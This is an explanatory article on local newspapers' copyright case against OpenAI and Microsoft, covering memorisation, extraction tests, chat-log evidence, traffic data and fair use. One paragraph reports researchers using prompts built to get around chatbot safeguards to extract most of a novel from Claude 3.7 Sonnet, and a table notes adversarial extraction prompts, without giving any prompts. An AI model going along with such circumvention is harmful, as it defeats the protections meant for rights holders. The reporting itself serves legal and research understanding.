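When a model trains on a news story once, its parameters shift slightly to make that story's wording more likely, and the next million pages shift them in other directions. If the same passage appears a hundred times, the small shifts can add up until the model continues it word for word. Larger models have more parameters to store such details.

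In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023), Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues gave models the first part of passages from their training data and checked whether the next 50 tokens the models produced matched the original exactly. A match was more likely when the passage appeared more often in the training data, when the model was larger and when the prompt was longer.

In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found that when a passage occurred ten times in the training data, models generated it about 1,000 times as often as a passage that occurred once.

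Chatbots are probably also more likely to reproduce articles with distinctive wording. An unusual opening may have only one possible ending, but a sentence that begins "The city council voted Tuesday night to" has thousands, and nothing favours the one the Concord Monitor printed. Formulaic writing also makes memorization harder for the publishers to prove, because a chatbot can match a few words of a routine crime report without having memorized it.

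All this suggests that the models memorized less local news than national news, by a wide margin. Other websites copy and quote a big Times investigation, so parts of it may appear in the training data hundreds of times. A school board story may appear only on the local paper's own site, and GPT-3 may not have been trained on it at all. OpenAI removed near-duplicate pages, which reduces this difference, but that would not necessarily remove a long quotation inside a different article.

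There would be exceptions. A report of a bizarre local crime that spread on Reddit may be easier to extract than a minor Times story from 1950. OpenAI's later precautions may also have protected bigger papers more. *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), by PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright filings, reports that OpenAI says it used a blocklist to filter out the older plaintiffs' domains. It is not known whether OpenAI did the same for the local papers.

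In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues used prompts designed to get around chatbots' safeguards and recovered about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel, nearly word for word, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They recovered only 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue. The gap may come from OpenAI's safeguards rather than from how much each model had memorized. A chatbot may therefore contain a text that it rarely repeats, which matters for the publishers' claim that the model itself is a copy.

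### What experts could extract from the models

Experts on both sides of the older cases have run tests on news articles. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) summarises the results, and OpenAI chose which figures to include.

| Test | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert, ordinary prompts | Prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles, giving more than 68,000 answers | No verbatim copying |
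| OpenAI's expert, adversarial prompts | More than 9,400 prompts aimed at 19 articles, one from each outlet | On average, 2.3% of an article's content |
| Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis | More than 250 million prompts, including on non-public models and with special settings | Some text from fewer than 2.6% of the articles, and on average under 4.4% of each of those |

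For a 600-word story, 4.4% is about 26 words, and copying that little may not infringe copyright. But the average could include a few articles from which the experts extracted hundreds of words, and those would be the strongest examples in court.

The Times alone asserts rights in about 6 million articles, according to PPC Land, so if 2.6% of them were affected, that would be more than 150,000 articles.

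The same percentage would amount to far fewer articles for the local papers. The five registered publishers have about 7.6 million tokens in C4, or roughly 18,000 pages of average length, and 2.6% of those is about 460. The true number is probably lower, since other sites copy local stories less. The five would need to find those articles to prove that the models memorized their work, and the older plaintiffs' experts needed an enormous number of prompts to find theirs.

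### The chat logs OpenAI had to hand over

These tests show what a determined expert can extract. To find out what ordinary users received, the news organizations that sued earlier asked for a sample of 120 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The plaintiffs accepted this as a first step, but OpenAI then objected to handing over all 20 million.

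Magistrate Judge Wang ordered it to do so in November 2025. Judge Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, finding that she had properly weighed users' privacy against the relevance of the records.

By then OpenAI had delivered a version with more than 19 billion redactions, an average of roughly 950 per conversation. Judge Wang called it "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering factual evidence.

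In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more conversations. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text. They appear to be two collections, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, that OpenAI had already assembled for Project Giraffe. OpenAI later said that the plaintiffs had been able to inspect the larger one since April 2025.

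### Twenty-four matches in 20 million conversations

OpenAI's expert searched the first sample of 20 million conversations for the older plaintiffs' articles and found 24 instances of verbatim copying, a rate of 0.00012%, or about one in 830,000 conversations. Experts for the Times and the Daily News group reported almost the same rate, 0.00011%, and the other plaintiffs' experts reported lower rates. The lowest was The Intercept's, at 0.000002%. That would be less than half a conversation in 20 million, so the rates cannot all refer to the same sample.

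Experts found 68 alleged instances across all 108 million conversations, or about one in 1.6 million. OpenAI cites these instances in answering the claim about removed bylines. The older conversations therefore do not seem to have contained more copying than the later ones, even though they predate the filter. But the experts may have defined a match differently.

The longest verbatim passages that OpenAI mentions were 29 and 43 words long. The tests the local publishers rely on produced much longer ones, presumably because they involved pasting in the start of an old newspaper article and asking ChatGPT to finish it, which few people do.

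The news plaintiffs object mainly to how OpenAI assembled the sample. In their July motion for sanctions, they say OpenAI deleted or replaced about 10% of the conversations selected for it, some through continuing deletions and others because of what OpenAI called a processing error. The second version also still had many redactions, which covered some of the plaintiffs' names and web domains. The plaintiffs want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury that ChatGPT's records contain "substantial and systematic" copying.

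The 2 million missing conversations would probably not have added much verbatim copying. Even if they had contained it at ten times the normal rate, the total would have roughly doubled, to fewer than 50. Redactions could matter more, because blacking out a name in the middle of a copied sentence may prevent a match. The plaintiffs' best objection is that the sample contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web. The two older collections contain no such conversations, so the sample is the main evidence of how ChatGPT used the newspapers' live pages.

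The local publishers cite OpenAI's figure of more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. If each had one conversation a week, a rate of one in 830,000 would produce about 1,100 copied passages a week.

OpenAI's expert looked only for the older plaintiffs' articles, so the results don't directly show how often ChatGPT repeats the local papers. If it had repeated a paragraph from the Daily Hampshire Gazette, that would not be among the 24. A new search might still find little, because the local publishers may have only roughly 300,000 pages in C4, while the older plaintiffs assert rights in 10.8 million articles, about 36 times as many. At the same rate per article, 20 million conversations would be expected to contain fewer than one match for all 35 publishers together.

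The count also covers only verbatim copying in the consumer version of ChatGPT, not close paraphrases, Microsoft's Copilot, or the products that businesses build on OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2025) said in a letter to the court that the plaintiffs had conceded that at least 99.99% of the 20 million conversations were irrelevant to their claims. The plaintiffs disputed that, but even by OpenAI's figure, as many as 2,000 conversations could be relevant, far more than 24.

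### What a chatbot copies from a live page

Retrieval may be the more promising basis for small papers' claims, because it does not depend on memorization and a local paper's story may be the only page on the web that answers a user's question.

OpenAI's September memorandum describes retrieval in more detail. ChatGPT first receives search results from Bing with a short snippet of each page and uses them to choose which pages to request. It then passes only an excerpt of each fetched page to the model. The user does not see the excerpts, and OpenAI says it limits how many words from one source can appear in the answer.

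Copying can therefore happen in the snippet, the fetched page, the excerpt or the answer. OpenAI says it received only a snippet from Bing, and never requested the page, in more than 96% of the instances the earlier plaintiffs complain about. In such cases, the local publishers' claim that each retrieval copies one of their articles would be much weaker. When ChatGPT fetches the page, it makes a copy even if the answer is entirely in new words, and OpenAI would need a defence such as fair use.

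The local publishers allege that the chatbots' answers reproduce their reporting "oftentimes verbatim or in close paraphrase", but again give no example. Public evidence from the older cases does not show how often this happens, partly because the plaintiffs' figure for the share of sampled conversations that used retrieval is blacked out.

Microsoft may face a ruling on this question before OpenAI does. The news plaintiffs who sued earlier are, for now, seeking summary judgment on chatbot answers and retrieval only against Microsoft, while their sanctions motion against OpenAI is pending, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026).

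*AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), by Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the source of excerpts from published articles. It reported that ChatGPT correctly identified only one of ten excerpts from the San Francisco Chronicle, even though the paper's owner, Hearst, had a deal with OpenAI. The test gives a rough idea of how chatbots have handled regional news, but it measured attribution rather than copying, and the tools have changed a great deal since.

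The local papers could run a more relevant test at little expense. An editor could ask ChatGPT and Copilot about 20 stories that only that paper had covered, save the answers and compare their wording with the paper's articles. Unlike the tests of older models, this one would not require anything OpenAI has withdrawn.

### When a summary infringes

The publishers have a harder case if the chatbots' answers turn out to be summaries. Judge Stein dismissed the Center for Investigative Reporting's claims about summaries in April 2025, explaining that works are not substantially similar if they share only "general or underlying facts and ideas, which are not copyrightable" (Southern District of New York, *Opinion*, 2025, quoted by OpenAI).

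Later that year, Judge Stein allowed book authors to continue with claims about ChatGPT's summaries of their works. The two rulings can be reconciled. A novelist invents the plot and characters, so a detailed summary of a novel can take protected material even if every sentence is new. A summary of a news article can repeat facts such as a council's vote without taking protected material, because the reporter did not invent them.

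News summaries can infringe copyright if they follow the original too closely. OpenAI cites Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline, a 1999 decision of the federal appeals court in New York, for the rule that anyone may restate facts. But the court found that most of the disputed summaries, which were English abstracts of Japanese business news, infringed because they were close to direct translations.

The local publishers could have a good claim if a ChatGPT answer followed a long feature paragraph by paragraph and kept the writer's structure and imagery. Columns and restaurant reviews may support their strongest claims, since more of the text is the writer's own expression than in other articles.

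## Whether chatbots cost local papers readers and income

A chatbot's summary of a news story can take readers away from a newspaper even if it copies none of the reporter's wording. The publishers say they are losing readers and income, but they give no figures. Public data suggest that few Americans get local news from chatbots. The steepest measured falls in traffic to news sites have been in visits from Google, which is not a defendant.

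### The four harms the publishers allege

In paragraphs 186 to 189 of *Richner Communications, Inc. v. Microsoft Corporation*, the publishers say they suffer four harms when people get their work elsewhere without paying:

- they lose income from subscriptions, licences and other direct contracts;
- they lose advertising income, because fewer people read the printed papers or visit the websites;
- licensing partners and advertisers become less willing to sign agreements; and
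- the papers find it harder to attract and keep journalists, which weakens them further.

The publishers do not say how many subscribers any paper has lost, which advertisers left or which reporters resigned. The dollar figures that follow in their complaint are about the defendants' gains, such as OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March 2026. The publishers don't need to put a number on their losses at this stage, but they will need evidence of them later, partly because harm to the market for the articles is one of the fair use factors.

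There is little public evidence about the last two harms. Some of the publishers license articles to other media companies, museums and libraries, and a letter from a library that had cancelled because of ChatGPT would help their case. AI companies' demand for news content seems to be growing. CJR reported in December 2025 that Microsoft was planning a marketplace to pay news organisations when AI products use their content, with Copilot as the first buyer. That supports the publishers' argument that they are missing out on fees, but it does not show that existing partners have left.

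Zhao and Berman (2025) found in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* that the share of job advertisements for editorial and content work rose at the news companies they studied. This measures how many journalists those companies wanted and doesn't show whether a six-person paper in Idaho can keep its reporters.

### Three causes that need separating

A paper could lose some visits because OpenAI trained on its old articles. A model that learned from a 2018 story about a school budget might answer a question about that budget, though few people look up old school budgets. The main loss from training is probably the licence fee that OpenAI did not pay. No traffic study isolates the effect of training, because that would require comparing ChatGPT with a version trained without the papers' articles.

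Chatbot answers that draw on live pages are a more direct threat because they can replace a visit to today's story. Surveys of chatbot use and counts of visits from chatbots are mostly relevant to this threat.

The third cause is Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that Google began showing above its ordinary search results in May 2024. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft is responsible for them. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, also shows AI summaries, but the main studies of search traffic mostly cover Google.

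### How many people ask chatbots for local news

In August 2025, Pew Research Center asked 5,153 US adults how often they got news from chatbots. According to Pew's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, 2% said often, 7% sometimes and 75% never. Fewer than 1% preferred chatbots to other sources of news. In another Pew poll that year, covered in Mediaite's *Overhyped?*, 1% said they would turn first to a chatbot for information about breaking news, compared with 28% for search engines and 36% for their preferred news organisation.

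Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) reports that 49% of US adults now use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. Their use of chatbots for news may not have grown as fast. An international survey described in the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that weekly use for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, but Press Gazette reported that it did not rise in the United States or Britain.

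None of these surveys asked specifically about local news. OpenAI's *A Different Path on Local News* gives the best figure, about a million ChatGPT prompts a week seeking local news. CJR reported that this figure was for US users as of February 2026. Most of the prompts were about community events and businesses, crime and emergencies, or courts and public policy. By mid-2025, Americans were already sending ChatGPT more than 330 million prompts a day, according to Madhyamam Online, so local news accounted for at most about one prompt in 2,300.

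A million prompts a week, spread evenly over the roughly 5,400 local papers in Dudley's count, is about 185 per paper. The publishers' nearly 400 outlets would account for about 74,000 a week, or 320,000 a month. Even if each prompt replaced a visit to a newspaper's website, the total would be small compared with the 2.3 million monthly online users that WEHCO alone reports. This estimate is rough because OpenAI decided what to count as local news, its figure leaves out Copilot, and usage may have grown since February.

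### How many readers chatbots send back

The Reuters Institute also asked people in 27 countries and territories how often they clicked through to the original news source. Only 4% said they always or often did so from a chatbot, compared with 19% from a search engine. Both percentages include people who never use the service for news, so they don't show how likely its users are to click. Only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, which means that more than four in ten of those users said they always or often clicked through. People may overstate how often they click.

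Chartbeat, which measures traffic for thousands of news and media sites, has better evidence because it records actual visits. Its report *Pageviews are down, but AI’s impact is complicated* found that visits from ChatGPT more than tripled in a year, but chatbots together still supplied less than 1% of page views. At that rate, a small site with 5,000 page views a day would get fewer than 50 from chatbots. There appears to be no comparable public figure for Copilot.

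The visits may also go mainly to OpenAI's partners. ChatGPT sent news sites more than 25 million visits in the first five months of 2025, up from under 1 million a year earlier, according to estimates from the web analytics company Similarweb cited by The Decoder. The Decoder said the increase had reached at least the outlets OpenAI had chosen to work with. None of the 35 publishers is known to have a partnership with OpenAI.

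However, a paper can get few visits from chatbots without being harmed much by them. If only a few people ask ChatGPT about a town, it will send the town's paper few readers but also take few away.

### The fall in visits from Google

News sites have lost far more traffic from search. *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives Chartbeat's newest figures, while *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) uses Similarweb's estimates for top US news sites. For local papers, *Local newspaper traffic keeps falling, but some outlets posted sharp gains* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) summarises a November review by Nieman Lab, a journalism research site at Harvard. The review found that many of the most-visited local newspaper sites had fewer visits in July, August and September than a year earlier. One of them was PennLive, the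 website of the Harrisburg Patriot-News.

| Measure | Period | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All page views on Chartbeat's network | 2024 to 2025 | −6% | Chartbeat |
| Page views from Google Search | December 2024 to December 2025 | −34% | Chartbeat |
| Visits from Google Search to hundreds of publishers | July 2025 to July 2026 | −40% | Abu-Fadel |
| Search traffic to small sites | Two years to early 2026 | −60% | PPC Land |
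| Search traffic to large sites | Two years to early 2026 | −22% | PPC Land |
| US visits to top news sites | November 2024 to August 2026 | −30% | Flynn and Fischer |
| Visits to PennLive | August 2025 to August 2026 | −34% | Abu-Fadel |

The 60% fall at small sites is relevant to the publishers' case because Chartbeat defines small sites as those with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, which probably describes many of the publishers' outlets. But the category is not limited to newspapers, and the figure covers only visits from search. A site that got a quarter of its traffic from search would lose 15% of its total traffic if search visits fell by 60%. Some sites have made up part of the loss with visits from email, apps and links on their own pages, although Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) suggests that bigger companies have been better at this.

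Flynn and Fischer's comparison also starts at a peak, since November 2024 was the month of a presidential election.

Google's AI summaries probably caused much of the fall in search traffic. Zhao and Berman found that search visits to 30 newspaper sites stayed broadly stable for the first 18 months after ChatGPT's release, then fell once Google introduced the summaries, called AI Overviews. Google also changed its ranking system in August 2024, which could account for some of the fall. The president of the search analytics company Semrush says in Digiday's *How AI search is changing publisher visibility* that about a third of Google searches now trigger a summary.

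ChatGPT could still have caused part of the loss. Someone who once searched Google for "Concord school budget" may now ask ChatGPT, and the Concord Monitor would see one fewer visit from Google. Chartbeat's figures cannot distinguish these people from those who still use Google but read only its summary.

Zhao and Berman did find one early decline that Google's summaries cannot explain. Direct visits, mostly from people who type in a site's address or use a bookmark, began falling before May 2024. Chatbots may have contributed, but so may a general loss of interest in news. The evidence for an early effect is also weak. In an earlier version of the paper, described by PPC Land, total traffic was broadly stable through mid-2023, and a fall that November was not statistically significant.

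### What happened when newspapers blocked the crawlers

Zhao and Berman tested whether news sites keep more readers by blocking AI companies' crawlers, as they might if chatbots take readers by using the sites' pages. They compared sites that told the crawlers to stay away with sites that had not yet done so or never did. The large sites that blocked the crawlers had about 7% fewer weekly visits over the next six weeks. Three sources of traffic data gave similar estimates, so the drop was unlikely to be only in visits by bots, though the estimate from a panel of human readers was imprecise.

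Zhao and Berman suggest that newspapers that blocked AI crawlers lost readers because chatbots mentioned them less often. If so, appearing in chatbots' answers brings a newspaper readers, which would weaken the publishers' argument.

The result may not apply to small papers, though. Even the least-visited of the 30 newspapers in the main sample had about 450,000 visits a day. Among news sites ranked 101st to 500th by traffic, the estimated effect was close to zero, but the margin of error ran from a fall of about 9% to a rise of about 14%. The main analysis also ends in May 2024, when chatbots may have used live pages much less than they do now. When one paper blocks a crawler, the chatbot can still answer from other websites, so the test does not measure what would happen if all chatbots had to stop using newspapers' work.

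### Where chatbots get their local answers

A chatbot may also answer a local question without using a newspaper. Waugh (2026), in *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources*, reports on a test by Searchable, an AI search visibility company. Its researchers sent 30,000 prompts to five AI services, covering 20 questions about each of 100 British towns and cities. ChatGPT used council or government sources for 81.3% of questions and local news sources for 0.9%. A second measure, presumably covering a different set of questions, put local newspapers at 21.2% and national ones at 18.8%.

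If ChatGPT works the same way in the United States, some of the readers it takes from local papers are getting answers based on town websites and police statements. A paper would lose those visits even if no one had copied its articles, so the publishers could not blame the loss on copyright infringement. People are also going to official sources directly. According to Pew figures in *Local News Fact Sheet* (Coleman, 2026), 40% of US adults got local news at least sometimes from local government agencies or officials in 2025, up from 30% in 2018.

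A paper is probably most at risk when it alone has the story. If one reporter attends a zoning hearing and the town posts no minutes, ChatGPT can describe the hearing only by drawing on that reporter's work. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT is useful for finding local news only as long as journalists keep reporting it. But once the story is online, a user who gets an answer based on it may have little reason to visit the paper's site. A study reported in Nieman Lab's *The Daily Digest* (2026) found that ChatGPT covered news outlets' distinctive content in 54% of its responses but almost never credited the newsroom.

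### Losses that began before ChatGPT

In Coleman's figures, interest in local news was falling well before ChatGPT appeared. The share of US adults who follow it very closely fell from 37% in 2016 to 31% in 2018, and was 21% in December 2025. The share who got local news at least sometimes from a daily paper fell from 43% in 2018 to 33% in 2024, but rose to 36% in 2025, when chatbot use was growing fast.

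Paying for local news was already uncommon before chatbots. In 2018, 14% of adults had paid for it in the previous year, compared with 12% in 2025. In both years, about half of those who did not pay said the main reason was that they could find plenty of local news for free. Chatbots may give people another free source, but these figures show no sharp change since ChatGPT appeared.

### Proving one paper's loss

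National averages cannot show what happened to the Rye Record or the Mountain Home News, because a local site's traffic can jump or fall for reasons unrelated to AI. The Orange County Register gained 1.3 million visits in one month, a 54% rise, largely because of a chemical tank at risk of exploding, according to beSpacific's *Readers turned to these local newspapers for real-time safety updates* (2026). Abu-Fadel reports that visits to a Montana paper rose 49% after a redesign, and that visits to a Florida weekly more than doubled during a "best of" contest.

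To show a loss from chatbots, a paper would first need several years of traffic records, broken down by where visitors came from. It would also need records of subscriptions and advertising sales, ideally with the reasons customers gave for leaving. These records would help an expert account for the effects of big stories, price rises and changes at Google.

The paper would then need OpenAI's and Microsoft's records, which should show how often ChatGPT or Copilot used its pages in an answer and how many users clicked through. Suppose ChatGPT used a paper's stories in 10,000 answers a month and 500 users clicked. If a survey suggested that 2,000 of the users who received those answers would otherwise have visited the site, the net loss would be 1,500 visits a month. The paper could estimate the lost income from what it normally earns per visit in advertising and new subscriptions.

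The larger chains could also run an experiment. CherryRoad, for example, could block chatbots from the live pages of a randomly chosen half of its outlets for six months, then compare visits and subscriptions with the other half. This would measure only the effect of chatbots' access to live pages. The best evidence of loss from training would be what AI companies have paid similar papers to use their archives.

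## The fair use defence

OpenAI and Microsoft could admit copying the five registered publishers' articles and still win on both infringement counts, because fair use is not infringement under section 107 of the Copyright Act. Judge Stein has not yet ruled on this defence in the older news cases, where both sides set out their arguments in September and October 2026.

Judges weigh the four factors together: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. Purpose and market effect usually matter most. Judges also look at each use separately. If OpenAI trained a model on one Concord Monitor story and ChatGPT later fetched another from the paper's website, a judge could find that only the first copy was fair use.

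### The rulings so far

| Case | Material copied | Product | Ruling | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors Guild v. Google | Millions of library books | Book search showing short snippets | Fair use | New York appeals court, 2015 |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | 2,243 summaries of legal points | Legal search engine | Not fair use | Philadelphia appeals court, September 2026 |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Books, some bought and some pirated | Claude | Training fair, keeping a pirated library not | California trial court, 2025, then settled |
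| Kadrey v. Meta | Pirated books | Llama language models | Fair use on the evidence presented | California trial court, 2025 |

Only the Google ruling binds Judge Stein. Google scanned whole books without permission so that people could search them and see a few lines around each search term. The appeals court held that this was fair use because it gave people information about the books without giving them a substitute. OpenAI relies on the case for almost every part of its defence. The news organisations can reply that a chatbot's answer may replace the newspaper for a reader in a way that a few lines from a book usually don't replace the book.

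Thomson Reuters v. Ross is the first decision by a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed, built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for it, each with a legal question and several possible answers. The contractor based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service.

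In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) noted that Ross had run advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw and that some law firms had switched. Ross argued that it used the headnotes only in training and never showed them to users. The court treated training as an intermediate step towards a rival product and called the use "minimally transformative at best", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

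A headnote briefly and accurately describes a public event, a court's decision, much as a local news report describes a council vote. The appeals court found enough creativity in the editors' choices about what to include and how to word it, which should help the publishers if OpenAI argues that routine news stories have little or no protection.

The products are less alike. Ross's system, unlike ChatGPT, wrote nothing new, and its makers wanted it to replace Westlaw. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) pointed to both differences before the hearing. OpenAI did not build ChatGPT to replace the Daily Hampshire Gazette, although ChatGPT may sometimes do part of the Gazette's job. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed they were not deciding a generative AI case, but that copyright lawyers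 expected other courts to test the judges' reasoning almost immediately.

Advocates predictably disagree about the ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, published Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use.

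The same appeals court had favoured the copier in an April 2026 case about UpCodes, a website that republished copyrighted technical standards that governments had adopted into their building codes. The court thought this was probably fair use, even though UpCodes had copied the standards word for word. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* attributes the result largely to the standards organisation's failure to prove that UpCodes had taken its market. Ross, by contrast, conceded that its product and Westlaw's were "at some level" the same to a user.

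The two California rulings concern language models like OpenAI's, but the plaintiffs were book authors. In Bartz, Judge William Alsup called training "transformative—spectacularly so". He compared it to people drawing on books they had once read, and thought it would be unthinkable to charge them each time they did so. The plaintiffs did not claim that Claude's answers copied their books. Alsup did not excuse Anthropic for building a permanent library of pirated copies, and the company settled before any appeals court reviewed his reasoning.

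Most of the local papers' articles were on web pages that anyone could open, so Judge Alsup's objection to piracy helps the publishers only if they can prove that the companies got past paywalls. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, a filing in the OpenAI litigation that formally supports neither side, Sag (2026) accepts that lawful access may sometimes be relevant to market harm.

Judge Vince Chhabria also found training highly transformative in Kadrey. But he wrote that AI companies would generally need to pay for training material, because their models could flood the market with competing works. Meta won because the authors suing it had barely raised that argument and lacked evidence for it. The ruling is therefore more useful to publishers than its result suggests, provided they can produce such evidence.

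The New York Times says the California cases differ because the authors did not show that AI output competed with their books, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). The Times wants Judge Stein to follow the Supreme Court and the New York appeals court instead.

### Whether training and journalism have the same purpose

A use is transformative if it adds something new or has a different purpose, instead of replacing the original. In its September brief, OpenAI argues that news organisations wrote their articles to engage human readers, whereas OpenAI used them to teach a model general patterns of language and facts about the world. It says it wanted broad, varied text and did not single out news. A model trained on thousands of school board stories may learn how boards approve budgets and how reporters describe those decisions, without anyone reading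 the stories during training.

OpenAI also points out that more than a billion people use its models, as do the organisations suing it. The Times runs an internal tool called ChatExplorer on them and also uses them for advertising and branding campaigns. This supports OpenAI's claim that the technology is useful, but a newspaper can use a product and still object to how the company built it.

The news organisations answered in October with a 76-page brief, summarised in PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). They argue that OpenAI and Microsoft copied articles for the same purpose the papers had, delivering news to readers. They rely on Warhol v. Goldsmith, a 2023 Supreme Court case about Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince. Under that decision, a company that copies for much the same commercial purpose as the original needs a further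 justification. The news organisations say OpenAI and Microsoft have none, because the companies' own experts admit that the models did not need news to generalise to text and tasks unlike those in their training.

The admission would apply even more clearly to local papers. By the rough estimate from C4, the publishers' text made up about one in every 2,000 tokens that GPT-3 processed, and the five registered publishers' share was about one in 33,000. OpenAI could have left out all of this text without noticing a difference in the model. It could say the same of almost any single website, but it could not have trained a model without a great many of them. The argument also hurts the publishers, since articles that added little to a model would not earn much of a licence fee.

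OpenAI probably has the better case on the purpose of training. Training a model on a 2018 budget story serves a different purpose from reporting the news, and both California judges thought the difference was large. OpenAI's commercial motive counts against it, but courts give that less weight when a use is highly transformative. The publishers' argument is stronger when ChatGPT looks up coverage of last night's council meeting and tells a user what happened.

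### Factual stories, copied whole

Copyright protects a novel more strongly than a news report, because more of the novel is the author's invention. OpenAI says the older plaintiffs' articles are published and highly factual, both of which favour fair use. Its examples include sports results from July 1941, a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics and a list of Colorado snow totals.

A local weekly prints plenty of material like this, such as school scores, police logs and meeting notices. It may also print a columnist's memories of the town's last dairy farm, which contain as much protected expression as many books. This factor could therefore favour OpenAI for some articles in the Riverdale Press and the paper for others.

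The companies copied whole articles, which would normally count against them. OpenAI replies that Google copied whole books, and that the appeals court in that case cared more about how much of each book the public could see. It also notes that experts in the Google case extracted 16% of a book through snippets, while experts in the news cases extracted less than 4.4% of an article on average, counting only articles from which they could extract any text.

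That comparison is less helpful for news, because 16% of a book in scattered snippets is little use to most readers, while the first sentence of a news story often contains the main point. OpenAI would answer that the main point is a fact, which anyone may repeat.

Neither of these factors is likely to decide the case. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* explains that the judge in the 2025 trial ruling in Ross decided both factors in favour of Ross. Ross still lost because the judge found for Thomson Reuters on purpose and market effect.

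### Answers that replace the article

Market harm is most direct when people read a chatbot's answer instead of the article. In the Google case, the appeals court accepted that authors might lose some sales because of snippets. It gave the example of a student who needs the year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio, finds it in a snippet and never buys the biography. The court did not count that lost sale as market harm, because the biographer has no copyright in the date.

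OpenAI says the same reasoning defeats the newspapers' complaint that ChatGPT satisfies people's demand for information. This is the hardest problem for a small paper, because people buy the Mountain Home News largely to find out what has happened in town, and copyright does not cover those facts. The paper would need to show that it lost readers to answers that took a reporter's wording or structure, and the publishers have no examples of such answers from their own papers.

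OpenAI also presents evidence that the older plaintiffs have not lost readers or income because of ChatGPT. Avi Goldfarb, an economist it hired, studied individual users' data and found that adopting ChatGPT had no effect on their visits to the plaintiffs' sites. The Times passed its goal of 12 million subscribers in 2025. More than 95% of the Times articles in the case came out before OpenAI existed, so training on them is unlikely to reduce demand for today's paper.

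The point about old articles also applies to local papers, at least for training, because the publishers' evidence about training data stops in 2019. The financial evidence may not apply to them, since few local papers have grown like the Times.

Goldfarb's method may not work for local papers either. Goldfarb had too little data to study individual users of The Intercept or the Center for Investigative Reporting, and looked at their overall traffic instead. A local paper such as The Rye Record would presumably be much harder to study.

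If nobody can measure the effect on a small paper, the result may depend on which side has the burden of proof. The news organisations say the companies must show there was no harm. The New York appeals court put that burden on the defendant in 2024, when it ruled against the Internet Archive's free lending of scanned books. Under that rule, OpenAI could still rely on national data, but a lack of data about a small town would weaken its case more than the paper's.

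### Lost licence fees

The publishers also say they lost the fees that OpenAI should have paid for their articles. The usual objection is that this argument is circular, because OpenAI owed a fee only if its copying was not fair use, which is what the court has to decide. Counting unpaid fees as harm would also make this factor favour the copyright owner in every case, since everyone who copies without paying could have paid.

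In a 1994 case about scientists at the oil company Texaco who photocopied journal articles, the New York appeals court counted lost licence fees only in markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Publishers already sold photocopying licences through a clearing house, so Texaco's copying reduced a real source of income.

Judges have disagreed about whether AI training has a market like that. Judge Stephanos Bibas wrote in the 2025 trial ruling in Ross that the effect on a potential market for AI training data "is enough", a statement Sag (2025) reported critically in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*. Levi, Feirman and colleagues (2025) reported in *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* that Ross had asked for a licence before it copied the headnotes. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees, Chhabria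 specifically to avoid circular reasoning.

In the October brief, Sag adds that existing AI deals do not prove that a general market exists, because companies may be paying for access or to avoid a lawsuit. Sag also argues that licensing content on the scale of the internet would be impossible.

Small papers have mixed evidence that a licensing market exists for their work. OpenAI's deal with Hearst covers local papers, so at least some local journalism has a price. But no plaintiff is known to have received an offer, and OpenAI could argue that a market for the Rye Record's archive was never likely to develop.

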